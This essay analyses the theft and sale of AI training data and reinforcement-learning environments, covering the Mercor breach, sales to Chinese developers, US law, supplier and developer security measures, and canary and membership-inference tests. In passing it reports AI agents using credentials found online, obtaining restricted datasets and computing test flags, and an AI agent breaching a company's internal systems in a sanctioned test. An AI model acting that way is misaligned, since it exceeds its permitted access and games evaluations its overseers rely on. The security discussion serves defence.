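In early December, the founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had such customers but denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He said Chinese customers brought in less than 1 per cent of revenue, according to Куликова.

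The headline accusation, that Mercor had sold China the data of OpenAI and Anthropic, could mean two things. If Mercor passed on tasks or rubrics that belonged to OpenAI, it sold something it had no right to sell. If it sold Alibaba a standard product that OpenAI also bought, the sale would ordinarily be lawful. The published evidence supports only the second reading.

Both critics compete with Mercor. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, had already said in July that his company doesn't sell to Chinese developers, and pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a result of other suppliers' sales (Inc. Russia). Micro1 would benefit if American developers took their orders away from companies that sell to China. Meta, which competes with Chinese developers, owns nearly half of Scale AI. Neither founder is neutral, though that doesn't make their criticism wrong.

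Foody's figure of less than 1 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the earlier 2 per cent. Mercor's revenue had grown to about $3 billion a year by November, so $40 million from China would have been about 1.3 per cent of it. Unless the two figures measure different things, Chinese sales must have dropped to less than $30 million a year. Even a share that small could be a large purchase for the buyer, since $30 million would buy 30,000 tasks at $1,000 each, more than 15 times as many as Mercor used to train Qwen.

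### What exclusivity protects

An American developer can keep a product away from Chinese rivals by paying for exclusivity. Exclusivity at four or five times the usual price would raise the cost of 2,000 tasks from $2 million to between $8 million and $10 million.

The premium is high because the supplier gives up later sales that would cost it almost nothing to make. If *p* is the ordinary price and *n* is the number of developers likely to buy, the supplier needs an exclusive price of at least

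*n* × *p*.

A price four or five times higher for exclusivity would make sense for a supplier that expected four or five buyers. It may also be what a rich customer will pay. According to ChinaTalk, developers buy exclusivity partly to keep their training recipes confidential. Suppliers want to sell a standard product widely before better models make it worthless.

Exclusivity protects a particular product, but the supplier keeps what it learns while making it. Suppose a supplier builds a PowerPoint clone for one developer and discovers that a tool returns nothing even when it has worked, as Mercor's did. The supplier can't sell that clone to anyone else, but its engineers will check for the same fault when they build the next one. The second customer gets a working product sooner and wastes fewer rollouts. ChinaTalk points out that Surge advertises this experience, offering "RL environments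 built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

A developer could ask for a wider clause that bars the supplier from making any slide environment for a competitor, but the supplier would charge more for giving up a whole line of business. Some developers instead limit what the supplier learns by keeping the environment themselves and ordering only parts, such as rubrics, reward functions or records of reasoning, as seanzcai describes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. The supplier still sees the specification, which reveals something about the developer's plans.

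### Whether theft adds much to what a rival can buy

The objection assumes that a supplier will sell the rival the same material or something equally useful. If that is true, the thief saves only the purchase price, which is small for an AI developer. The assumption holds better for some materials than for others.

#### Standard products

The objection is mostly right for standard products. If the six Chinese laboratories together spend $500 million a year, they spend an average of about $83 million each. Stealing 2,000 ready-made tasks would save a laboratory $2 million, or about 2.4 per cent of that average.

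Theft still matters when a supplier refuses to sell, as micro1 says it does, although the buyer could probably buy from a competing supplier instead. It also matters when the thief takes everything the supplier has, although the supplier then mainly loses future sales.

#### Exclusive products

A rival can't buy an exclusive product, but it can order a similar one, so theft mainly saves the time it would take to make the substitute. By the earlier estimate, a set of office tasks that is useful for a year falls in value from $2.5 million to $1.8 million over three months, which is about the minimum length of a contract with experts. Getting the tasks three months sooner would therefore be worth about $0.7 million.

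The owner could lose far more. It paid an extra $6 million to $8 million to keep the tasks from its competitors, and one stolen copy could defeat that purpose if it reached a rival. A developer therefore has reason to check the security of a supplier that holds its exclusive work, even if a thief would gain little.

#### A developer's own material

The objection fails for material that a developer makes itself or learns from its own tests: private evaluations, rulings on borderline safety cases, and the list of tasks it chose to keep, with its model's pass rate on each. No supplier can lawfully sell these. A rival could learn some of them by hiring one of the developer's employees, but an employee is unlikely to remember a thousand pass rates.

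Chinese developers' experience suggests that some of the best environments never reach the market. Notes by bayesiansapien (2026) on an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert report that Chinese laboratories found the data industry's quality relatively poor. *The data industry is still immature*, notes by tomwong001, adds that the laboratories usually did better by building environments in-house. Their researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams. These are second-hand summaries, and they are difficult to reconcile with the $500 million estimate unless the laboratories both buy and build environments.

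If they are right, stealing a developer's in-house collection would save researchers' time, and researchers are in shorter supply at Chinese laboratories. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

#### Cyber and biology environments

The purchase price of an environment that teaches a model to break into computers or design dangerous organisms is a poor measure of the harm its theft could do. A thief who saves $50,000 by stealing a set of working attacks may do far more than $50,000 of damage. If a supplier would sell the same set to anyone, that is a reason to examine the sale as well as the theft.

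ChinaTalk raises the concern that coding environments help models find and exploit software flaws, and that biology environments could help them synthesize genes and design weapons. It says the line between an acceptable environment and a dangerous one can be unclear, and that "right now, almost everything is kosher". But it doesn't establish that any of the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology, and it cautions that training on coding doesn't necessarily make a model able to attack computers.

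The closest thing to evidence is a list Tencent prepared of the training data it wanted. Roko's Basilisk says the list covered finance, cyber security and self-improving AI systems. The list doesn't show that anyone supplied the data, and "cyber security" could mean finding flaws to fix them.

A supplier can at least ask who a customer is and refuse to sell. A thief avoids that check, and so does anyone who buys from the thief. These environments are therefore worth protecting even if a supplier sells them to a few approved customers.

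### What American law restricts

The best-known US export controls on AI apply to advanced chips. Forbes BiH says that the trade in training data has so far faced no serious regulatory obstacles, though several existing rules could still affect some sales.

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. Suppliers can send most ordinary commercial software to China without a licence, but they generally need one to send it to a company on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to that list in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, for reasons unrelated to distillation. A container image is software, so a supplier would have to consider whether it needed a licence to sell one to Z.ai. It is less clear how the rules treat a set of written questions and rubrics, or the labour of experts who grade a model's answers.

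A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or limits bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China. It covers health, financial, biometric and genetic records, precise locations, and some government-related data. A medical dataset made from real patients' records or a collection of contractors' video interviews might contain such data, but a tax task about an invented company does not.

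Treasury sanctions forbid nearly all business with the people and companies they name, whatever the product. If Forbes is right that the trade faces no serious obstacle, the sanctions presumably don't cover the buyers Forbes identified. In 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", a label Tencent disputes. The list restricts the Pentagon's own contracts but doesn't forbid American companies to sell to Tencent.

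The United States also restricts investment in Chinese AI companies. An executive order of August 2023, in effect since January 2025, bans some American investments and requires investors to report others. Many international investment firms split off their Chinese businesses or left China before the order took effect, according to Wang’s *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The order does not cover data sales, but if a new rule did, suppliers might likewise drop lawful Chinese customers to avoid the risk of breaking it.

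### Proposals to restrict the trade

In October 2026, the advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE) called for targeted limits on sales of training data to Chinese developers and closer scrutiny of federal contractors that work for those developers. Its report says that "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased", according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

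Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had proposed a narrower approach in August. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that he said a company wanting government contracts shouldn't also help a Pentagon-listed Chinese company build better AI. Surge has done work for the Army and the Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July.

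McCaul's condition would affect suppliers unevenly. Mercor could easily give up its Chinese sales, which are 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue. AfterQuery, which reportedly earns half its revenue in China, might give up government work instead. Surge's military contracts were small, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news report critical of McCaul. If Surge's Chinese sales are larger than those contracts, it might also choose to keep selling to China.

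#### The case for restrictions

Supporters argue that the United States undermines its chip controls when its companies sell data that helps Chinese developers use scarce chips efficiently. The argument has become stronger as post-training has grown. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026. Lambert told Forbes that, after computing power, data quality matters most to how competitive a model is.

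CASE offers Kimi K3 as evidence that the sales are helping China catch up. This is weak evidence, because no one has shown how Kimi K3 would have performed without American data, and Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture.

There is also a safety argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would widen the lead and make slowing down easier. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, supporters could use the same argument to justify any restriction.

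#### The case against them

The most direct cost is lost revenue, which would be moderate for the industry as a whole but could be very serious for a company like AfterQuery. The $500 million estimate equals about 11 per cent of the combined gross revenue of Mercor, Handshake AI, micro1 and AfterQuery, and a smaller share of an industry that also includes Surge and Scale AI.

American developers might pay part of the cost. Suppose a supplier sells a standard product to five developers, two of them Chinese. If it lost the Chinese customers, it would have to raise its price by two thirds to earn the same amount from the other three. Exclusivity should get cheaper, though, because the supplier would be giving up fewer sales.

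Chinese suppliers could also replace American ones. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals to turn their work into training examples. Both offer 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for a task that can take hours, and keep broad rights to reuse the results, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June, China's National Data Administration called for experts to play a larger part in this work. Forbes named both companies as customers of American suppliers, so they are building substitutes while they can still buy the American products.

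The argument depends mainly on how quickly these substitutes improve. Qian describes China's post-training data industry as very early-stage and says that Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data and environments. A ban would deprive Chinese developers of several generations of tasks if local suppliers need three years to catch up, but it would mostly give those suppliers more customers if they need six months.

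A ban might also achieve little if distillation provides much of the same skill more cheaply. Recent evidence on this is mixed. According to ChinaTalk, the French developer Mistral got most of Mistral Large 4's gains from reinforcement learning, while the Chinese company Xiaomi seems to have gained more on MiMo-V2.6 from supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers use distilled examples. ChinaTalk suggests that heavier distillation by Chinese developers may explain the difference.

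A rule limited to cyber and biology environments would avoid most of these costs, because suppliers could keep selling tasks about tax and slides. It would still need a workable definition of which environments it covers. A test like ExploitGym, which rewards a model for breaking into a program, is easy to classify. A coding environment in which the model has to find and repair a security flaw is harder to classify, because it teaches a skill that both defenders and attackers use.

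Restricting sales would also make stolen copies more attractive. If Mercor had to turn away a Chinese developer, the data stolen in March might be that developer's quickest way to get the same tasks, provided the stolen files include any. A government that limited sales would therefore have to make sure suppliers could protect the files they were no longer allowed to sell to such buyers.

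## How developers and suppliers can keep data from being taken

A set of environments passes from contractors to a supplier, then to a developer, and sometimes on to an outside tester or a hosting company. Someone can copy it at any of these places, and a measure that protects it at one often doesn't protect it at the next. Locking down a contractor's computer, for example, doesn't stop an intruder who has the supplier's passwords.

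### At the contractor

A supplier can make contractors work inside a remote desktop, a computer in the supplier's data centre that they see and control through a window on their own machine. The task files stay in the data centre, and the supplier can switch off downloads, printing and copying text out of the window, so a contractor can't attach 200 rubrics to an email. Malware on the contractor's laptop would find no task files to copy, but it could still record the screen.

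A remote desktop can't stop someone from photographing the screen. At 20 kilobytes per task, the instruction and rubric fill about seven screens of 3,000 characters each. A contractor who works on ten tasks could photograph them all in about 70 pictures and turn the pictures into text with ordinary software. Copying all 2,000 tasks this way would take about 14,000 pictures. Remote desktops therefore work well against bulk copying but badly against a contractor who leaks their own work or the project's labelling instructions.

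Assuming each desktop costs $50 a month, desktops for 400 contractors would cost the supplier $60,000 over a three-month project, compared with about $2.5 million for writing the tasks. Lost time may cost more than the desktops, because a consultant who builds slides for a living has to give up familiar software and put up with a delay on every click.

The supplier can also split the work so that nobody sees a whole set of tasks. If no contractor handles more than ten, a rival who wanted 874 tasks, the number Applied Compute used to train GLM-4.6, would need copies from at least 88 people. Splitting a single task is harder, because whoever writes the rubric for a slide deck has to know what the deck is for, and graders who each see a different part of the labelling instructions will grade inconsistently. Splitting also doesn't stop a contractor from remembering the rules for ten tasks.

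Many contractors don't know whose model they are training. A feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) follows Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. Her managers spoke only of "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. Hiding the client's name makes it harder for a spy to choose a project to join, and a leaked rubric reveals less about a particular company's plans. But the rubric is just as useful for training without the name, and contractors may recognise a model from its answers. Contractors who don't know the client also can't tell whether the work breaks a promise to a former employer, or refuse to work for a company they object to.

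#### Monitoring and working conditions

Katya had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her own computer. Such software can catch a contractor who copies files or pastes in a chatbot's answers, but on a personal machine it may also record private messages and bank details. At least seven class actions against Mercor include complaints about monitoring and data collection, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

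Monitoring also creates a second copy of the client's material. If the software takes a screenshot every ten minutes, a three-hour task leaves 18 pictures, which could easily show most of a rubric. The Mercor breach allegedly exposed screenshots, among other things. A supplier that records only what happens inside a remote desktop, and deletes the recordings after a few days, would invade contractors' privacy less and hold less material that could be stolen.

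Hiring practices also affect the risk of theft. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. When she got her next offer, she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and joining an introductory video call on a Sunday evening. That is too little time to learn how to handle confidential files, and a person dropped without warning has less reason to keep a promise to the company. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so some dishonest people will get through even a careful background check. Steadier contracts would probably reduce the temptation to sell a rubric, though it is hard to say by how much, and they would raise the price of every task.

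### At the supplier

The supplier holds the largest collection, and an intruder with the right password can copy it without going near a contractor.

The most useful protection is to encrypt each customer's files with a different key and give each employee and program only the keys they need, so that an intruder who steals one key gets only one customer's files. This fails if an administrator's account can open everything or if customers' separate folders share a login. The blogger ajing (2026), working from published reports rather than the stolen files, writes that the Mercor data included 84 workspaces in Airtable, an online database tool, with tasks, rubrics and ratings for six developers. Mercor hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, the separate workspaces didn't protect the customers, perhaps because one login opened many of them.

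Separate keys for each customer slow the supplier down. An engineer who finds a fault in a PowerPoint clone has to fix each customer's copy separately and can't search one customer's files for a solution to another's problem.

#### Keys that expire

A short-lived credential is a key that stops working after a short time, for example an hour. A central service issues a new one each time a program proves its identity. Halborn, a security company, says the malware in LiteLLM gave the attackers credentials for Mercor's systems. The attackers had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, so many one-hour keys would have expired before anyone tried them.

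But malware that is still running can steal each new key as it arrives, and an hour may be long enough to steal useful data. Even with an upload limit of 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder could copy about 4 gigabytes in an hour, enough for more than 800 office tasks with their documents.

#### Checking software before installing it

A company pins a software package by listing the exact version it accepts and that version's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The installer rejects anything else. A supplier that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed the two malicious ones. But known flaws in a pinned package stay in place until someone updates the list, and the update itself may bring in a malicious version.

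A waiting period deals with most of that second problem. The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for a few hours at most, so a rule against installing anything less than a week old would have kept them out. The supplier would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Pinning and waiting cost very little compared with the other measures and would have blocked this route into Mercor, but they don't protect against an employee typing a password into a fake login page.

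#### Deleting what the customer already has

An intruder can't steal files that the supplier has deleted. If the supplier encrypts each customer's files with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including the backups. It has to separately find and delete any data in chat messages, screenshots and contractors' notes.

The supplier needs the files for a while to repair faulty tasks, and it will want to keep standard products to sell again. Deleting the supplier's copies therefore suits exclusive and custom work, which is also what a rival can't buy.

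### At the developer

Under need-to-know access, employees can open only the datasets their work requires. OpenAI instead kept most of its code in one repository for years, and anyone who could read the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work, according to people quoted in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

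The shared repository's size and complexity may have discouraged some thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the shared repository.

An internal AI assistant can undo need-to-know limits if it reads every document and answers every employee. It should be able to open only the documents that the person asking could open. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room had used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications. OpenAI has begun using AI models to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems, according to Help Net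 Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

#### Logs and the people who read them

Logs of who opened which file make it easy to notice an employee who reads 1,000 rubrics in an afternoon when colleagues read 20. A thief who takes files slowly is much harder to notice. Linwei Ding, for example, made 1,000 uploads from Google over the course of a year, or about four per working day.

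Companies also need people to investigate security alerts. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all initial alerts before a human analyst sees them. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both hiring investigators with counter-intelligence experience, mostly at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), citing the recruitment analysts Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic had advertised 33 such jobs in 2026 by late November, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI had advertised 22, up from 9. Salaries for all 55 jobs would total between $11 million and $27.5 million a year, a small sum for firms that spend billions on computing.

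Developers also train their staff to recognise spies. OpenAI tells employees to leave clothing with its logo at home, use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Such training helps protect secret methods, which people can reveal in conversation, but matters less for a set of 2,000 tasks, which is too long to recite.

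Leak investigations can intrude on employees, as monitoring does on contractors. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Huxiu, which cites foreign press reports, the security team had opened their personal phones during a leak inquiry and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three denied leaking anything and wrote that the dismissals were destroying the openness OpenAI once valued. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but searching private phones may discourage employees from reporting dangers as well as from leaking rubrics.

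#### A grader that returns only scores

A developer can keep its rubrics, tests and answer keys on a separate server. When the model finishes a slide deck, for example, the training software sends the deck to that server, which returns a score. Engineers can run the environment without having the rubric on their machines, and the model can't find the rubric by searching the computer it works on.

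A thief can still work out the answers from the scores. Suppose a test has 500 questions with four options each. If the server reports which answers were right, the thief can get the whole key by submitting all A, then all B, then all C, because the answer to any remaining question must be D. If the server returns only the total, the thief can change one answer at a time and see how the total changes. This takes at most two submissions per question plus a starting one, or 1,001 in all. The server therefore has to log submissions and limit how often each person can make them.

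Such limits work for an evaluation, which a developer runs occasionally, but reinforcement learning needs constant scoring. Beam's 100 million rollouts in four weeks required about 41 scores a second, and training would stop if the grading server did. The server keeps the rubric secret, but an insider with permission to use the training system could still train their own model against the grader.

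The supplier could instead run the grader itself and sell scores without handing over the rubric. A thief who broke into the developer's systems would then find no rubrics. But the developer would have to send its unreleased model's answers to a supplier that also works for its competitors, which most developers would consider a worse risk.

#### Isolated test machines

Code written by a model may attack the machine it runs on, so developers run it in a sandbox, a computer with few connections to anything else. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for all such code. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised job can't reach the internet or internal systems by itself. These barriers also hinder a human intruder who takes over a sandbox. They wouldn't have stopped agents from calculating the flags in ExploitGym,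 but a secret seed on the grading server would have, with little extra work.

Isolation works only as long as nobody weakens it. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had often modified the sandboxes for their own work, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

#### The cost in research speed

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI companies' leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so close. When access to data is restricted, researchers lose time asking for it and may never discover that a colleague's failed experiment explains their own. OpenAI and Anthropic also use their open research culture to attract staff.

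In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a push, possibly the same one, that took more than 250 people from security, product and research work. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, but because of the danger of the models themselves, not data theft.

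Restricting access to datasets slows research less than DePue suggests. A researcher working on slide-making tasks seldom needs the rubrics for tax tasks, and hardly anyone needs the answer key to a biological weapons test. Restricting code and experimental results slows research most, because researchers reuse them across projects. A developer could restrict access to its evaluation data and suppliers' exclusive tasks first and leave more of the rest open.

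### At outside testers and hosts

A test maker that stores its questions with a hosting company can encrypt them and keep the key elsewhere, so that anyone who breaks into the host gets unreadable files. In July, OpenAI's agents could read at least some of the private test material they found at Hugging Face, because its main protection was Hugging Face's permissions system.

Encryption protects test questions only until someone runs the test, because the machine has to decrypt the questions and whoever controls it can then read them. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the computer's owner, reduces this risk but is slower and harder to set up.

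Access agreements didn't stop OpenAI's agents, a few of which got approval for restricted datasets. Data owners would catch many false applicants if they wrote to each applicant's employer to confirm the request, but this would delay honest researchers by a day or two.

Outside testers, such as the one Ofonagoro linked to three developers, need the same separation between customers that data suppliers need. If a host needs a key to another company's model, as Fireworks AI did, the customer can supply a key that works for only one model, has a spending limit and expires when the job ends.

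Attackers can also get in through ordinary office software. In October, the security company Cathedral Systems targeted the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT, as part of Anthropic's programme for finding flaws. Within 12 hours, according to Huxiu, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test affected a limited number of systems and no weights or code. Rubrics pasted into a chat message are exposed in the same way, even if the developer guards the dataset carefully.

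### One set and one stolen login

Suppose a supplier is writing 2,000 office tasks for a developer over ten weeks. It delivers six simulated applications at the start and 200 tasks at the end of each week, and does the same amount of work for four other customers. After six weeks, an intruder steals an engineer's login and copies everything it gives access to. The table uses the prices from the earlier cost comparison and again assumes that three quarters of the material suits the rival that receives it. The rival also pays engineers $200,000 to get each customer's files running, regardless of the number of tasks, so its saving falls faster than the number of tasks stolen.

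| Measures in place | What the intruder copies | Saving to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 tasks, 30 applications | $7.8 million |
| Separate login for each customer | 1,200 tasks, 6 applications | $1.6 million |
| The same, plus deletion two weeks after delivery | 400 tasks, 6 applications | $0.6 million |
| The same, with the applications behind another login | 400 tasks | $0.3 million |

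Separate logins and deletion remove more than 90 per cent of the saving. Some of the rest comes from the applications, and few of the supplier's staff need to copy those once those are working.

Remote desktops and split tasks would not help here, because the engineer's login gives direct access to the finished files. The developer's logs, sandboxes and need-to-know rules protect only the developer's copy. An expiring login would help if the intruder waited until the next day. But 400 tasks with their documents are only 2 gigabytes, which would take about half an hour to copy at 100 gigabytes a day. Pinned packages would have stopped the theft if the intruder got the login through a malicious update.

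The supplier could send each rubric to the developer's grading server as soon as the rubric passed its checks, and keep no copy. The intruder would then get the instructions and finished decks for the delivered tasks but would have to pay someone to write the rubrics.

None of these measures protects the labelling instructions, which everyone on the project needs until the last week. The supplier can leave out sensitive details, such as the developer's name and its current model's pass rates, but an intruder will still be able to read the rules themselves.

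### Supplier contracts and audits

A developer can require these measures in its contracts with suppliers. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, but by early December 2026 no developer was known to have published new security terms for its suppliers. Developers may have made demands privately, since attackers could also use a public list to learn what to expect.

The most useful contract terms are separate keys for each customer, a deadline for deletion, a list of subcontractors and hosts, and prompt notice of any intrusion. Prompt notice matters because a developer that finds out in time can stop using a leaked test or rewrite a leaked safety rule. Mercor's letter to its contractors is dated 25 June, almost three months after the intruder got in. The date it told its customers isn't public.

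A promise to delete files is hard to verify, and damages are a weak deterrent for a start-up that couldn't pay them, so the developer may also want the right to send auditors. They can check whether one login opens several customers' files and whether the supplier pins its software packages to fixed versions. But an audit describes the systems on the day of the visit, and a small supplier's systems change every week. Developers that use the same supplier could share one audit report, so that separate audits don't repeatedly interrupt its work.

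Strict terms would also favour large suppliers. A ten-person company that makes good tax environments probably can't meet RAND's SL3. If developers then moved their orders to two or three big firms, each of those firms would hold more customers' material and attract more skilled thieves. A developer could avoid this by letting a small supplier work inside the developer's own systems, so the supplier doesn't have to store anything.

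### Official guidance

The main official document is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence companies and government departments, not for frontier model developers or their data suppliers.

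Several of its ten general practices would limit theft. The agencies advise organisations to classify data by sensitivity, control access accordingly, encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing, and erase drives securely before reusing them. They also say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A developer that followed this would guard its rollout logs as carefully as the tasks they record, which is sensible because the logs contain much of the same material.

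Most of the detailed guidance concerns tampering. The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and a permanent record of every change, so that an organisation can tell if someone has poisoned its data. These measures don't detect a thief who only reads the files, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. The agencies also suggest that buyers require dataset providers to certify formally that their systems are free of known compromised data. A developer could ask for a similar certificate on how data is stored and deleted.

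Two of the recommendations do not fit this industry well. A permanent record of changes conflicts with deleting a customer's files, although a supplier could keep the hash of each task and delete the task. The agencies also mention decentralised learning, in which each owner trains a model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model. Suppliers could then keep their data, but a developer would have to send them its model, which is far more valuable than the tasks.

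### Government help for suppliers

After the Mercor breach, Kannegieter proposed that the US government help protect data suppliers that matter to national security by sharing intelligence about threats, testing the companies' defences and helping them respond to attacks. He argues that companies will invest less in specialised data if others can get it from hackers without paying. The National Security Agency (NSA) already offers cyber security services to defence contractors, and the FBI's Business Alliance Initiative advises private firms on infiltration and assesses their weak points.

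Mercor's revenue tripled in the months after the breach, so this one theft doesn't appear to have discouraged investment. The case for government help is stronger for threats that a company can't detect by itself. The intruder was in Mercor's systems for up to six days. If a government agency had found Mercor's stolen keys on a criminal server, it could have warned the company in time to cancel them. A Google analyst later found other companies' logins on such a server. Such a warning would cost the government little and wouldn't require it to see any customer's files.

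Testing and incident response would cost more and are harder to justify for a company valued at $20 billion, which can hire the same specialists. A small supplier of biology or cyber environments has a stronger case for help, because theft of its files could harm people outside the contract. The government would also have to decide whether to protect companies that sell to Chinese developers. It could make help conditional on giving up those customers, but a thief could do just as much harm with the files of a supplier that refused.

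## How to show that a model was trained on stolen data

An owner who suspects theft needs one kind of evidence to show that someone took a copy of the files and another to show that someone trained a model on it. Mercor has confirmed that an intruder downloaded data from its systems, but nobody has publicly shown that a model was trained on that data. The best evidence of both copying and training comes from something the owner planted in the files before the theft.

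### Planted links and passwords

A canary is a unique string planted in a file. It can show that a model has trained on the file, and also that someone has copied it. Web addresses and login details that nobody has a reason to use work well for detecting copies. The owner's server records every visit to a planted address, so one visit shows that someone has opened the file.

A canary should be impossible to guess. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of leaks in software that runs AI models, puts a new identifier with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, into every request it sends. Before each test, the researchers' program records which identifier went into which request and checks that the identifier isn't already in the place it will search. A later match therefore points to a single request. A supplier that sells slide tasks to five developers could likewise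 put a different web address in each copy, and a visit to one of the addresses would show which copy had leaked.

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested AI services with canaries by sending them nearly two million prompts, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a real key to an empty Amazon cloud account (Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*). Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt (Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*).

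The secrets turned up in several places:

- Attackers had copied requests at three companies that host AI models. In the worst case they took about 200 keys in late October, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of calls. None of the three companies knew until Dragos told them.
- Resellers on an AI marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.
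- Some US-based providers passed prompts on to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link appeared in an internal company chat in China.
- Someone in China opened another link 24 days after Dragos sent it, according to *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

Some leaked prompts were sent under a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to prevent storage. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped three of them after the study and is adopting its own canary tests.

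The link in the company chat shows that someone there had read the prompt, but not that the company trained a model on it. The stolen keys give only a minimum for the amount of copying. The 200 keys came from about one prompt in 10,000, and a thief can copy a prompt without using the key inside it. An unused canary is therefore weak evidence that the files are safe.

A fake key that triggers an alert when someone tries it works well in the requests that a developer sends to an outside model for grading, since these can contain rubrics and unreleased answers. It works less well in environments, because agents search files and try what they find. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents used account credentials that they had found on Hugging Face. If a supplier hid a fake key in a simulated company's email, a paying customer's model might try it during training and trigger the same alert as a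 thief. The supplier can avoid this by putting the key beside the rubric, where the model can't see it.

Software can also send an alert automatically. NVIDIA has shown how to add canary tokens to model files in Pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. A container image could do something similar, but it couldn't send one from a training cluster with no internet connection.

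### Why training leaves a trace

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training text. If training raises the probability of the right token from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the loss on that token falls from 3.9 to 1.6.

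A membership test uses this effect to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version, described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), classes a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low enough. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions differ between items it was trained on and items it wasn't. They found that models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable to this attack, including when the training data was hospital discharge records.

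### Why a simple test can accuse the innocent

A model can have a low loss on a text it was never trained on. Any capable model will easily predict "the total must match the source document", because many people have written something similar. An owner who accuses a developer therefore has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that a model not trained on the text would seldom give the same result.

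Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that outsiders can't measure a membership inference test's false positive rate for a commercial model. Outsiders would have to train the same model repeatedly without the disputed text, but they don't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and a single run would cost too much.

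Researchers have tried three substitutes, all of which Zhang and colleagues reject:

- **Newer text.** The owner compares the model's loss on the disputed text with its loss on text written after the model's training data ends. But a tax task from 2027 would mention rules that didn't exist in 2025, so the model would find the older task more predictable even if it had seen neither.
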